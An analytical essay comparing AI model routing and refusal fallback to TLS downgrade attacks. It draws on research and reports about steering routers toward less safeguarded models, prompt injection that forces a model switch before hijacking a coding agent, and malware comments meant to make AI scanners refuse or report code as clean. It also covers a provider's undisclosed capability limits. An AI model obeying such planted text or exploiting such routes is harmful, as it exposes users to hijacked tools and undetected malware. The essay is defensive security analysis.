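Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt raised a further objection in 2024, that an attacker can use several models together to do what none of them would do alone. The usefulness of one model's answer then depends on what the others have supplied. In the research example, suppose the first model gives harmless-looking answers that are useless alone but raise the value of the second model's harmful answer from 5 to 60. The expected harm after the move is then 0.20 × 60, or 12, instead of 1, so the move that looked safe is worse than leaving the request with the first model.

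External testing of Fable 5.1 gives some support to this objection. According to paddo, the testing company Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 about 6,500 requests over 74 hours but could not get the model alone to produce a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). Trajectory Labs did obtain four exploits, each with the help of a second, less capable model.

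## Whether choosing a model is a negotiation

In a TLS handshake, the client and the server each specify what they will accept, and a fixed rule chooses from those options. An AI service makes more of the decision itself, although the user may pick a model from a menu and allow or forbid automatic switching. But a service that reads a request to decide which model will answer it could still repeat the server's mistake in Logjam by acting on text that someone other than the user inserted.

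The argument that routing recreates the weakness in TLS has four premises:

1. The available models differ in strength.
2. The choice among them depends on data that an attacker can influence.
3. Without the attacker, the victim would have got a better model.
4. The victim cannot tell what has happened in time to avoid harm.

Models differ in strength, but only by category, so the attacker needs a switch to a model with weaker versions of the particular safeguards blocking the attack. Whether the other premises hold depends on who the attacker is.

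| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| A user seeking harmful help | The whole request | The provider or the public |
| The author of planted text | One file, web page or email that the model reads | The user |
| A reseller or gateway | Every message in both directions | The user |
| The provider | The router, the models and the notices to users | The user |

### A choice that depends on content

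A TLS client and server fix their configurations before they connect, and the data the user then sends doesn't affect what they negotiate. The function Nego in Bhargavan and colleagues' formal definition therefore needs only the two configurations as inputs. A router or safety classifier reads the user's request, so the definition needs the request as a third input to cover model choice.

Let C be the user's settings, S the service's models and rules, and R the function that picks a model. Let x be the request as it would have been without the attacker, and x′ the request that the service received. The user has suffered a downgrade if

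R(C, S, x′) is weaker than R(C, S, x)

in the category of harm at stake. Suppose a user has selected Fable 5, left automatic switching on, and asked for a summary of some program files. R(C, S, x) is Fable 5. If someone has added a passage to one of the files that trips the cybersecurity classifier, R(C, S, x′) is Opus 4.8.

It is hard to know what x was, because an honest author might have written the same passage for good reasons. In that case x already contains the passage, the switch follows the service's policy, and there is no attack. A TLS client can detect a changed list of suites because it has a record of the list it sent. Nobody in this example has a clean copy of the file, so an attack may differ from an accident only in the author's purpose.

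Shafran and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an attack against the operator's policy. They call the property they want to protect control-plane integrity, where the control plane is whatever decides which models handle a request. Their example is a policy that the expensive model may handle at most a fraction ε of all requests:

requests sent to the expensive model ÷ all requests ≤ ε

If ε is 0.2, an attacker who gets 30 of 100 requests routed to the expensive model has broken the policy. The definition doesn't require a clean version of any request. But it covers only violations of the policy, and a policy about cost doesn't prohibit sending a dangerous request to a cheap, poorly safeguarded model. To count that as an attack, the operator would need a policy about safeguards, such as a list of which models may handle each category of request.

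### A user seeking harmful help

A user who wants harmful help writes the whole request, which gives them plenty of influence over which model answers. Shafran and colleagues found that adding text to queries could get them routed to the expensive model. They suggested that steering requests away from a suitable model might also help an attacker get past safety checks, but left that to future work.

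TLS assumes an attacker between two honest ends, but here the user, who is one of the ends, is the attacker. The request reaches the provider exactly as the user wrote it, so x′ is the same as x, and under the adapted definition there is no downgrade. A closing check like the Finished message would succeed, because the user's and the provider's records of the conversation would match. The attack harms the provider, which wanted a better safeguarded model to handle such requests, or the people the answer helps the user harm.

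The provider could instead let x be the same request in ordinary wording, and count any worse outcome as a downgrade. That is closer to what the provider objects to. But people word the same request in many ways, and there is no record of an "ordinary" version that the user then altered.

The premise that a downgrade can't be detected also changes. The provider knows which model answered because it ran the model, but it doesn't know that the request called for one with better safeguards. If the router had detected that, the steering would have failed.

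The closest case in TLS is a client that deliberately offers only export-grade suites. No one has tampered with its list, so the server can protect itself only by refusing those suites. Similarly, an AI provider can decide which models a request may reach and how well to safeguard each one, but checking messages for tampering will not help.

### Server-side request forgery

*PROMISQROUTE*, published by the security company Adversa AI in August 2025, instead compares steering a router to server-side request forgery, an attack on web servers that fetch things on a user's behalf.

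A website might, for example, ask a user for the address of a picture and then fetch the picture from that address. The web server usually sits inside the company's network and can reach machines that outsiders cannot. If an attacker enters the address of an internal database instead, the server fetches the data and returns it to the attacker. Every message is genuine, and the fault is that a stranger's input controls how the server uses its access.

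Adversa AI compares the router to the server, the wording of the request to the address, and a model with weaker safeguards to the internal machine. This comparison fits a hostile user better than the one with TLS, because it needs no third party and no altered message. The provider is also clearly the victim in it.

The company has some stake in the comparison, since it credits its co-founder Alex Polyakov with helping to discover and popularise server-side request forgery. Its evidence that the attack worked on ChatGPT is also indirect. It inferred that the model had changed because replies came faster and requests succeeded after being reworded, but conceded that it could not be certain which model had answered. Rewording a request can also get a different answer from the same model, as ordinary jailbreaks do.

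In SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability*, Polyakov called the method an evasion attack on the router. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a classifier puts it in the wrong class. Both this term and request forgery can apply to the same attack, since evasion describes how the attacker fools the router and request forgery describes whose access the attacker then exploits.

The request-forgery comparison is weaker when anyone can select the less well safeguarded model from a menu. An internal database is off limits to outsiders, but a hostile user who can already choose the model gains nothing by fooling the router. The comparison matters most where users can reach a model only through the router.

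The other weakness concerns the remedy. A web server can often do its job with a fixed list of permitted addresses. Adversa AI recommends the equivalent for routers, which is never to choose a model based on what the user wrote. But a predictive router is designed to judge how hard a request is, which requires reading it. Adversa AI acknowledges that fixed routing costs more and cannot adjust to each query.

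### Text that someone else wrote

The comparison with TLS works much better when the attacker is a third party who plants text for a model to read, because the user and the provider are then both honest. For example, both may want a document summarised, while the attacker has written something in it to change which model does the work. This attacker is weaker than a man in the middle, because they can only add text and have to wait for a model to read it.

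Text the user didn't type can influence the choice of model because the safety classifiers check everything the model reads. Anthropic warns users that "a fallback can be triggered by content you didn't type".

Kaplan (2026), in *A PDF Picked My Model*, tested this in July with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Kaplan selected Fable 5 and asked for a summary of a harmless one-page handout on undergraduate biology, but an Opus model wrote the summary. The same thing happened when the tool fetched the handout from a web page. An attacker can therefore cause a switch with harmless material that sets off a false alarm.

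Kaplan, whose company sells software for monitoring such switches, also described how an attacker might use one. The attacker could first force a switch from Fable 5 to an older model, then use planted text that fails against Fable 5 but succeeds against the older model. Kaplan didn't test this, but someone else had tried a version of it earlier the same month.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Claude Code with (Fable-5) Opus-4.8*, a tester who writes as veganmosfet (2026) ran ten sessions asking Claude Code to summarise a folder containing a single file. Text in the file triggered Fable 5's classifiers every time, and the tool switched to Opus 4.8. In all ten sessions, further planted text then led the tool to download and run a program without fully inspecting it. The tester had turned off the prompts that normally ask for permission before the tool runs a command, so a user with ordinary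 settings would have had a chance to stop the attack.

The ten sessions show that planted text can force the switch and that Opus 4.8 can then fall for an attack, but they don't show that Fable 5 would have resisted. A few days later, veganmosfet tried to hijack Fable 5 itself (*The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, 2026). Fable 5 ran the malicious program in four of ten sessions and spotted it in two. In the other four, the classifiers caused a switch and the session stopped there.

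Fable 5 was thus hijacked in four of the six sessions it finished, and Opus 4.8 in ten out of ten. The tester concluded that Fable 5 was probably more robust, but the two tests used different planted text, and the numbers are small. Even if both models were equally easy to hijack, there would be about a one in eight chance that both failed attacks fell among Fable 5's six sessions.

Larger tests give mixed results. Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often planted text succeeds within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports rates of 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, 2.8 per cent for Fable 5 and 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Moving from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 roughly doubles the attacker's chances on this test, while moving to Opus 5 lowers them slightly. But Anthropic judged Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 broadly comparable across its tests of attacks on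 agents (models that carry out tasks with tools).

Anthropic now sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 but cybersecurity ones to Opus 4.8, so an attacker who can choose the topic of the planted text may be able to choose the weaker model. But according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a retry after either Fable model refuses is permitted only on those two Opus models, so planted text cannot send the request to a much older model.

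In tests on their own machines, researchers have forced switches to a model that, on at least one benchmark, is less well safeguarded against planted text. No attack of this kind on a real victim is publicly known.

Whether the user notices in time depends on how closely they are watching. Anthropic shows a notice when the model changes and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. Someone reading along has a fair chance of seeing this, but a tool that works unattended may run many commands before anyone looks. Unattended programs were similarly vulnerable to Logjam, because nobody was there to give up on a slow connection.

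If a user turns automatic switching off, the system pauses instead of switching to a different model, which removes the attacker's opportunity to force a switch. Switching is off for developers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models unless they set it up.

### Malware that provokes a refusal

Malware authors have already used planted text to set off an AI model's safeguards. In June 2026, the security company Socket reported malware called Hades in packages on PyPI, the main public collection of reusable Python code. Hades stole passwords and access keys from programmers' computers, according to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*. Many of the infected packages were tools for biology research or had names related to AI.

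The malware's main file began with a long comment, which a computer ignores when it runs the program. The comment contained fake instructions to an AI model and a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. An AI scanner reading from the top would reach this request before the malicious code and might refuse to continue.

Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, reports the researchers' view that the comment could make a poorly designed scanner refuse, become confused or reach a verdict before it got to the malicious code. They thought older methods, such as searching for known patterns and observing what a program does, would still work.

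ESET, another security company, later found the same trick in an attack on a target in Ukraine and named it GuardBreaker. A Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099 had added a comment to a script with a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. The script was meant to install a program that the group uses to deliver further malware. ESET took the comment as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to use AI. In other recent attacks, the group had checked for conventional analysis tools.

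These reports are good evidence of what the attackers intended, but they give no example of a scanner that let malware through because of the text.

ESET also describes planted text that works without provoking a refusal. One malicious package contained instructions for any model reading it to report that the code was clean. Another repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would reach its limit on input length before it got to the malicious part. The weapons text, by contrast, exploits a safeguard, so it should work best on the models that refuse most readily.

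Whether the trick amounts to a downgrade depends on what the scanner does after a refusal. If it treats the missing verdict as a pass, the file gets no AI check. This resembles stripping the offer of encryption from a mail connection, which leaves the victim with no protection instead of weaker protection. If the scanner sends the file to a less capable model, the malware's author has forced a fallback, and the second model may miss something the first would have caught. Kaplan warns of a similar loss when a security agent drops to a less capable model and stops following up on subtler alerts.

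If a scanner treated a refusal as suspicious, the trick would work against the attacker. ESET recommends further checks when a model gives no answer, and that no model alone decide that code is safe. Users of a general assistant have no such easy rule, because many honest documents discuss biology or computer security.

### Resellers and gateways

Many applications reach their models through another company. To use the commercial routing services that Shafran and colleagues describe, a developer changes a few lines of code so that every request goes to the service, which picks a model and forwards the request. Adversa AI points out that there can be several such intermediaries. A business may buy software from a company that buys model access from a reseller, which buys it from OpenAI, and each of them can add its own routing.

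An intermediary of this kind has the same access as a man in the middle. Encryption protects the connections to the gateway and from the gateway to the provider, but the gateway itself has access to the unencrypted text. Ops at Scale's *Risks LLM Supply Chain* warns that a gateway can often read the full request, including access keys and any tool output, and may be able to rewrite the reply. The proxies that Alashwali and Rasmussen describe create the same danger in TLS.

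*RerouteGuard* (2026) considers an attacker who adds specially prepared text to another person's query before it reaches the router. This attack would suit someone who can alter requests but not control the routing. A dishonest gateway can more simply request a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for and label the answer with the expensive model's name.

All four premises can hold in this case. The two models may differ in safeguards as well as price, the gateway controls the choice, and the customer would otherwise have got the model they ordered. The customer is also unlikely to notice, since the label on the answer comes through the gateway and the text alone is poor evidence of which model wrote it. The motive would usually be money, but a customer who gets a model with weaker safeguards is exposed to planted text whatever the motive.

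This is therefore the closest match to a downgrade attack on TLS, and the attacker's job is easier in one respect. In Logjam, the man in the middle had to break a 512-bit key exchange to forge the Finished message. A gateway usually has nothing to forge, because the customer and the provider never compare their records of the request and the model.

### The provider

The provider has more control over the choice of model than any outsider, but the comparison with TLS is weaker if the provider is treated as the attacker. In the formal definition, a TLS server's own preferences help determine the correct result. A provider that changes its rules changes S, and therefore the correct result R(C, S, x), so the change doesn't count as a downgrade.

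Users can still get less than they expected. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported an example from June 2026. The 319-page system card released with Fable 5 disclosed that the model would give less effective help with some work on developing advanced AI, and that users would not see when this happened. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and defended them as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. After strong criticism from researchers, it apologised the day after the release and said it would make the limits visible.

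Users stayed on the same model, and the limits reduced its capability without loosening any safeguard. But both premises about the victim held. Affected users would otherwise have got better answers, and although anyone could read the general policy, no one could tell from an answer whether the policy applied to them.

Visible notices don't remove all doubt either. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not easily tell whether they were getting Fable 5 or a less capable model under the same name, even though Anthropic announced its switches for cybersecurity and biology.

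TLS does not protect a client from a dishonest provider, because it secures only the connection to a server the client has already decided to trust. The server can do what it likes with the data it receives. A customer who doubts the provider would need both a contract that names the model and an independent way to check that the provider complies.

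## Steering a router toward a less safe model

Text added to a request can make some routers pick a cheaper model with weaker safeguards. Researchers have also found that some routers send most harmful requests to the cheaper model even without such text.

Most of the evidence comes from four routers that Ong and colleagues released with RouteLLM. All four compare an estimate with the threshold α, but they make the estimate in different ways:

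- The similarity router looks up past questions that resemble the request and gives the most weight to the votes on the closest ones.
- The matrix-factorisation router turns the request and each model into lists of numbers, then combines them into a score for each model.
- The BERT router is a version of BERT, a small language model from Google, trained to predict whether the expensive model will win, lose or tie.
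- The LLM router is a version of Llama 3 8B, a larger language model from Meta, trained to rate from 1 to 5 how well the cheap model would answer.

### Steering requests up

Shafran and colleagues mostly steered requests to the expensive model, which raises the operator's costs or gets the attacker better answers than they paid for. They used a computer search to find ten-token strings that raised a router's estimate. The strings looked like gibberish, and an attacker could put the same one in front of every request.

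In most of the tests, the expensive model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the cheap one was a compressed version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. The thresholds sent about half of ordinary requests to each model. The tests used 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. When the attacker knew how the router worked, the strings moved an average of 94 per cent of the requests that would have gone to the cheap model to the expensive one. Strings made for one router and used on another still moved 70 per cent.

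The strings' effect varied more across commercial routers. On Unify, they diverted 79 to 91 per cent of the requests that would have gone to the cheap model and multiplied the bill by about 1.7. On NotDiamond, they diverted only 15 to 21 per cent. On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 strings sent every request to GPT-4o, which made the bill more than eight times as high. The other 31 had no effect.

Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Rome Attack*, also steered a router by adding text to requests, and they needed to see only which model it chose. After 120 trial requests costing $0.98, the added text raised the share of requests that OpenRouter sent to expensive models from 27 to 74 per cent, averaged over six test sets. The researchers did not study attacks aimed at safety.

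### Steering requests down

In an appendix, Shafran and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knew how the router worked could steer requests to the cheap model. The table shows how many requests that would have gone to the expensive model went to the cheap one instead.

| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 67% | 77% | 78% |
| BERT | 29% | 50% | 80% |
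| Similarity | 24% | 9% | 48% |
| LLM | 1% | 5% | 4% |

Steering down was harder than steering up on every router. On the LLM router it backfired, and the strings moved 21 to 55 per cent of the cheap model's requests to the expensive one. *RerouteGuard* reports a similar reversal and suggests that it happens because strange text makes a request look more complicated, which is the opposite of what this attacker wants.

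Shafran and colleagues used ordinary questions and recorded only which model the router sent each one to. Researchers have to send harmful requests to two models with different safeguards to find out whether steering a router toward the less safe one produces harmful answers.

### Harmful requests

*RerouteGuard* distinguishes attacks by whether the attacker wants to raise costs, lower the quality of someone else's answers, or get a harmful answer from a model with weaker safeguards. In the last case, the attacker is a hostile user.

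The researchers tested attacks with all three aims on the four RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the expensive model and Mixtral 8x7B as the cheap one. On the matrix-factorisation router, the most effective attack on quality diverted to Mixtral 95 per cent of the GSM8K problems that would have gone to GPT-4o, and the score fell from 38 to 15.

The safety tests used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, each in plain words and with each of four known jailbreak methods applied. An automated judge decided which of the 250 prompts got a harmful answer. The attack success rate was 10.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 76.0 per cent for Mixtral. The next table shows the results for routers choosing between the two models, each under the attack that was most effective against it.

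| Router | GPT-4o's requests moved to Mixtral | Attack success rate before steering | Attack success rate after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 92.4% | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| Similarity | 44.8% | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| LLM | 35.8% | 40.4% | 50.8% |
| BERT | 23.4% | 45.2% | 52.4% |

The added text might have worked as a jailbreak in its own right, instead of by changing the model. A simple calculation suggests otherwise. If w is the share of requests that Mixtral answers, and the added text has no effect on either model's behaviour, then

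attack success rate ≈ w × 76.0 + (1 − w) × 10.4

Before the attack, w was one half, so the formula gives 43.2 per cent, close to all four measured rates. After the attack on the matrix-factorisation router, w was 0.962, so the formula gives 73.5 per cent, and the measured rate was 73.4 per cent. For the other routers, the formula is within four percentage points of the measured rate. The change in which model answers therefore explains nearly all of the increase.

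Plain requests and short, readable jailbreaks were the easiest to steer. Long jailbreak templates were harder, perhaps because adding a few words changes a long text very little.

The attacks in the table needed access to the router's scores, except the one on the LLM router, which used readable text from an attacker who supposedly had no access. But the researchers prepared that text using the same four routers they then attacked, so a real outsider would probably do worse.

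With this particular pair, a hostile user would not even need the router, because anyone can download Mixtral and ask it directly.

### Harmful requests that go to the cheap model unprompted

*RerouteGuard* starts with half the harmful requests going to each model because it sets each threshold at the median of the router's estimates for the 250 harmful prompts. This even split is artificial, since a real operator would set the threshold using ordinary traffic.

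*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested three of the RouteLLM routers on harmful requests from AdvBench, using the default thresholds and without attacking the routers. The routers chose between GPT-4o, the expensive model, and Mistral 7B, the cheap one. The matrix-factorisation router sent only 4 per cent of the requests to GPT-4o, the BERT router 8 per cent and the LLM router 48 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

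Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to all the requests, while GPT-4o gave none when the requests were worded plainly. With the matrix-factorisation router choosing between them, about 96 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests would therefore succeed. But when the researchers rewrote the requests using persuasion techniques, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of them.

*RerouteGuard*'s thresholds support these findings. The matrix-factorisation router's median estimate was 0.10 for the harmful prompts, compared with 0.16 for MT-Bench, 0.24 for MMLU and 0.26 for GSM8K. If an operator set the threshold to split any of those ordinary test sets evenly, more than half of the harmful prompts would go to Mixtral. The BERT router shows the same pattern, but the LLM router's median estimate for harmful prompts falls within the range for ordinary questions, which is consistent with the 48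 per cent that Kassem and colleagues measured.

This probably happens because these routers judge requests largely by subject. Kassem and colleagues found that the routers sent almost all programming and maths questions to the expensive model, including ones easy enough for the cheap model. Adding maths or programming words to requests on other subjects moved 98 per cent of them to the expensive model. Of the 48 harmful requests that went to the cheap model, 45 closely resembled examples in the router's training data.

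Someone could in principle plant such a bias. RouteLLM's training data includes votes from Chatbot Arena, and Tang and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can manipulate votes on such sites. But none of these studies tested whether false votes could change where a router sends harmful requests.

Two routers on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies, handled harmful requests very differently. One chose between two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and sent 69 per cent of harmful requests to the larger model. The other chose between Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sent only 10 per cent to Sonnet, the more expensive model. Kassem and colleagues measured where the requests went but not how often the Bedrock models gave harmful answers.

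If a router sends a harmful request to the cheap model without anyone manipulating it, that is not a downgrade attack under the definition adapted from TLS. Similarly, the web server at www.fbi.gov chose a weak 512-bit prime without any interference.

### How much the age of the models matters

The models in the safety tests all date from 2023 and 2024. The routers may still behave the same way with newer models, but the harm they can do depends on the gap between the models' safeguards:

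rise in attack success rate ≈ rise in w × (cheap model's rate − expensive model's rate)

For the matrix-factorisation router, w rose by 0.462 and the gap was 65.6 percentage points, which gives a rise of about 30 points. The gap can be much smaller between recent models. In Anthropic's coding test, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 differed by 6.7 points in how often they refused malicious requests, so steering the same share of requests from one to the other would give a rise of about 3 points.

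The safety gap between models may be wider in commercial services that combine models from several companies. None of these studies measured the gap in a current service, so their percentages are a poor guide to today's risk. However, they show that a router trained only on quality can fail to send harmful requests to the model with better safeguards.

### Adversa AI's claim about GPT-5

In August 2025, Adversa AI claimed to have steered ChatGPT's router to a model with weaker safeguards by using a few ordinary words. Its best evidence is a comparison of three attempts using the same complex jailbreak. The jailbreak failed with GPT-5's default setting. It worked, and the answer came almost at once, when the testers added a short preface meant to make the request look simple. It failed again, after almost a minute of processing, when they selected the reasoning model by hand.

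A successful downgrade would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. Adversa AI reports a single outcome for each attempt, and it began investigating because GPT-5 was already refusing some requests and answering similar ones. The preface might also have worked as part of the jailbreak, or led the same model to reason for less time. GPT-5 was not hard to jailbreak at that point. *AI Social Engineering*, a United Nations University article, reports that two other teams, SPLX and NeuralTrust, jailbroke it within a day of its launch.

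Adversa AI also suggested that the answers might have come from GPT-4o or another older model. A switch within GPT-5 is more likely, since its router chose between GPT-5's own fast and reasoning models.

Shafran and colleagues tried four plain instructions on the RouteLLM routers, each asking for the request to be treated as complex, and concluded that they did not work well. The results varied widely between routers. On the BERT router, one instruction moved at least 98 per cent of the cheap model's requests up to the expensive model. On the matrix-factorisation router, none of the four moved any requests up. Instead, they sent the expensive model's requests down to the cheap one, including 31 to 66 per cent of them on MT-Bench and MMLU and all of them on GSM8K.

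Ordinary words can therefore influence a router, sometimes towards a downgrade, but an attacker could not have predicted the direction from their meaning. A RouteLLM router treats an instruction as more text to score, whereas GPT-5's router took account of the user's explicit intent, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). A request for a certain kind of answer was therefore supposed to influence GPT-5's router.

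This makes it plausible that Adversa AI's preface led the router to select the fast model. OpenAI said the following month that its reasoning models resisted adversarial prompts better, which also fits the claim. But the three attempts cannot show that a change of model caused the jailbreak to succeed. That would require repeating each attempt many times, with a record of which model answered.

Tang and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they tried to steer GPT-5's router toward its reasoning model. They asked 50 questions with and without added text, and an AI judge preferred the answers with the added text 64 per cent of the time. If the text had no effect, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in fifteen. The answers also became closer in style to the reasoning model's. This is better evidence than Adversa AI's because it covers more cases, but it is still indirect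 and concerns steering in the opposite direction.

### What became of ChatGPT's router

OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan on 11 December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Those users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, by default. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent, but had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users.

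Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the router. *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how OpenAI moved it in March 2026 to a settings menu, where users could choose to let ChatGPT switch automatically to the reasoning model. The setting remained for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI let business customers redirect the router's reasoning requests to a smaller reasoning model. With GPT-6, OpenAI lets users choose how much reasoning ChatGPT does.

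Removing the router made the fast model easier for a hostile user to reach, because the user can now select it or may get it by default. This helps the attacker if the fast model is easier to jailbreak.

One automatic switch depends on how much someone uses a model instead of how they word a query. According to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), from July 2026 people who reached the limit for GPT-5.5 Instant got GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which did not appear in the menu. A user could reach Mini just by sending enough messages.

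### Filters for odd text

The first defence that researchers tried was to look for gibberish. A standard measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text surprising:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the language model gives each token, based on the tokens before it. The perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, and 200 if that probability is 1 in 200.

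Shafran and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, an old model that takes little compute to run. On GSM8K, with strings made for the similarity router, a perplexity limit of 55 caught 97 per cent of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the ordinary ones. The researchers then changed their search to find strings with ordinary perplexity. With one of the new strings, the same limit caught none of the altered requests. The new strings still moved an average of 81 per cent of requests to the stronger model, down from 94 per cent with the original strings.

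An attacker can also use readable text from the start. In *RerouteGuard*'s tests, a perplexity filter caught none of the attacks written in readable language.

Other general defences did little better. Prompt Guard, a small model that Meta trained to detect jailbreaks and planted instructions, flagged most attacks but also nearly all ordinary requests. Llama Guard, Meta's filter for unsafe content, did about as well as guessing, which is unsurprising because the requests in this test were harmless questions with added text. Letting all four routers vote didn't help either. At least 99 per cent of the attacks still succeeded, because text that worked on one router usually worked on the others.

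A second language model could judge whether each request looks natural, or rewrite it before the router reads it. Shafran and colleagues doubt that either is practical, because an extra model call for every request uses up the savings routing is meant to produce. Rewriting can also make the answers worse, and attackers can search for text that looks natural to a language model.

Shafran and colleagues suggest that operators either reject flagged requests or send them to the cheap model. Sending them to the cheap model counters users who are trying to run up costs, but it helps users who are trying to evade safeguards if the cheap model has weaker ones. To defend against attacks on safety, operators should send flagged requests to the better safeguarded model, although an attacker could then trigger the filter deliberately to raise the operator's costs.

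### Comparing a request with ordinary ones

*RerouteGuard* proposes a detector of the same name that learns to tell whether two requests are of the same kind. The researchers trained it on three types of pairs: two ordinary requests, two with added attack text, or one of each. The detector compares each new request with four ordinary requests from the training data and blocks it if it differs in more than half of the comparisons.

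Voting reduces the effect of single mistakes. If each comparison wrongly votes against an ordinary request 10 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, at least three of the four votes will be wrong about 0.4 per cent of the time (4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴). The real benefit is smaller because all four comparisons include the same request, so their mistakes tend to occur together.

A version of the detector that judged each request alone, without the pairs, wrongly flagged more than 85 per cent of ordinary MMLU and GSM8K questions. The full detector was more than 99 per cent accurate and took 0.009 seconds per request, less than any of the four routers.

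The paper reports a false-alarm rate below 2.5 per cent in one passage and below 4 per cent in another. The detector wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of a separate set of 11,421 difficult but ordinary questions.

Even a false positive rate of 2.5 per cent is high if attacks are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack and the detector catches 99 per cent of attacks. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 2,500, so about 96 per cent of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Sending flagged requests to the better-safeguarded model would do less damage than blocking them.

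The researchers also tested attackers who adapted to the detector. Attackers who could see only its scores failed completely. Those with full access to its inner workings still steered 26 to 32 per cent of requests, compared with 86 to 99 per cent without the detector. Keeping the detector private would make this full-access attack harder, but an attacker might build a copy to practise on, as Tang and colleagues did with routers.

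For safety, a bigger gap in the evidence is that the researchers trained and tested the detector only on text that steers requests toward the expensive model. That text makes simple requests resemble complicated ones, and the detector learned to treat simple requests as normal. Text that steers requests toward the cheap model has to make them look simple, so the detector may well miss more of it. The detector also has nothing to detect when a hostile user adds no text and the router sends the plain request to the cheap model anyway.

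### Choosing and training the router

An operator can also pick a router that is harder to steer. Of the four routers, the LLM router was the hardest to steer down in Shafran and colleagues' tests, and it sent the largest number of harmful requests to GPT-4o in Kassem and colleagues' tests. But in *RerouteGuard*'s tests, readable text still moved about 36 per cent of its harmful requests. The matrix-factorisation router was the easiest to steer down in all of Shafran and colleagues' downward tests except GSM8K, yet Kassem and colleagues chose it for their main experiments because it performed best. Operators who choose a router by its ordinary performance may therefore get one that is easy to attack.

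Kassem and colleagues suggest correcting the bias in the training data. An operator could extend that idea by training the router to send harmful requests to the model with better safeguards. This would help with openly harmful requests, but attackers could still disguise theirs, and none of these studies tested how well such a router would resist such attempts.

### Watching accounts

Operators can look for suspicious patterns across a user's requests. Shafran and colleagues suggest identifying users whose requests go to the expensive model unusually often and raising the threshold for sending their requests there. But some of these users will just have hard questions. A new account also has no history to judge, and an attacker can open many accounts, even one for each request.

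This defence suits attacks on cost, because the attacker has to steer many requests to do much damage. But a hostile user may need only one harmful answer. Steering one request in a hundred to the cheap model raises the share of their requests that goes there by at most one percentage point. Many honest users with easy questions would have a higher share.

Personal thresholds could even help an attack on safety. If the operator adjusts each user's threshold to keep the expensive model's share constant, someone who asks many hard questions will get a higher threshold. A harmful request from that user is then more likely to go to the cheap model. To avoid this, the operator would have to recognise risky requests and exempt them from the adjustment.

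### Routing without reading the request

An operator could follow Adversa AI's advice to ignore the wording of requests by choosing the model at random or based on the user's subscription or menu setting. This is the only defence here that stops steering completely, because no wording can influence the choice, however much the attacker adapts.

If the operator replaces content-based routing by sending every request to the expensive model, it loses all the savings from routing, which Adversa AI puts at 70 to 90 per cent. If it keeps the same split between models but assigns requests without regard to their content, the bill stays about the same and quality may fall.

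Routing at random would hardly change quality on some tasks. In *RerouteGuard*'s tests, GPT-4o scored 58 on GSM8K and Mixtral scored 14, so sending half the problems to each at random should give 36. The four routers, which choose a model based on each problem, scored between 33 and 38. GSM8K problems are all of a similar kind, so a router has little basis for sending them to different models. Ong and colleagues found that routers helped much more on some other tests, so an operator would need to measure the loss from random routing on its own traffic.

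A router that ignores the content of requests cannot be steered by their wording, but it can still send harmful requests to the cheap model. If it chooses between two models at random, a user who repeats a request five times has a 97 per cent chance of reaching the cheap one at least once. If it chooses by subscription, the user can buy the plan that uses the cheap model. Adversa AI therefore also recommends applying the same safety filter to every model.

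## Falling back to another model after a refusal

If a system tries a weaker option whenever the first attempt fails, an attacker can force it to use the weaker option by making the first attempt fail. Web browsers had this weakness until researchers at Google published the POODLE attack in 2014. AI services that pass refused requests to a second model work similarly, and how vulnerable they are depends largely on which failures trigger the second attempt.

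### POODLE

TLS lets a new browser and an old server agree on an older version of the protocol, but some faulty servers dropped the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't know. Browser makers worked around this with what Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, call a "downgrade dance". The browser offers TLS 1.2 and, if the handshake fails, reconnects offering at most TLS 1.1, then TLS 1.0, then SSL 3.0.

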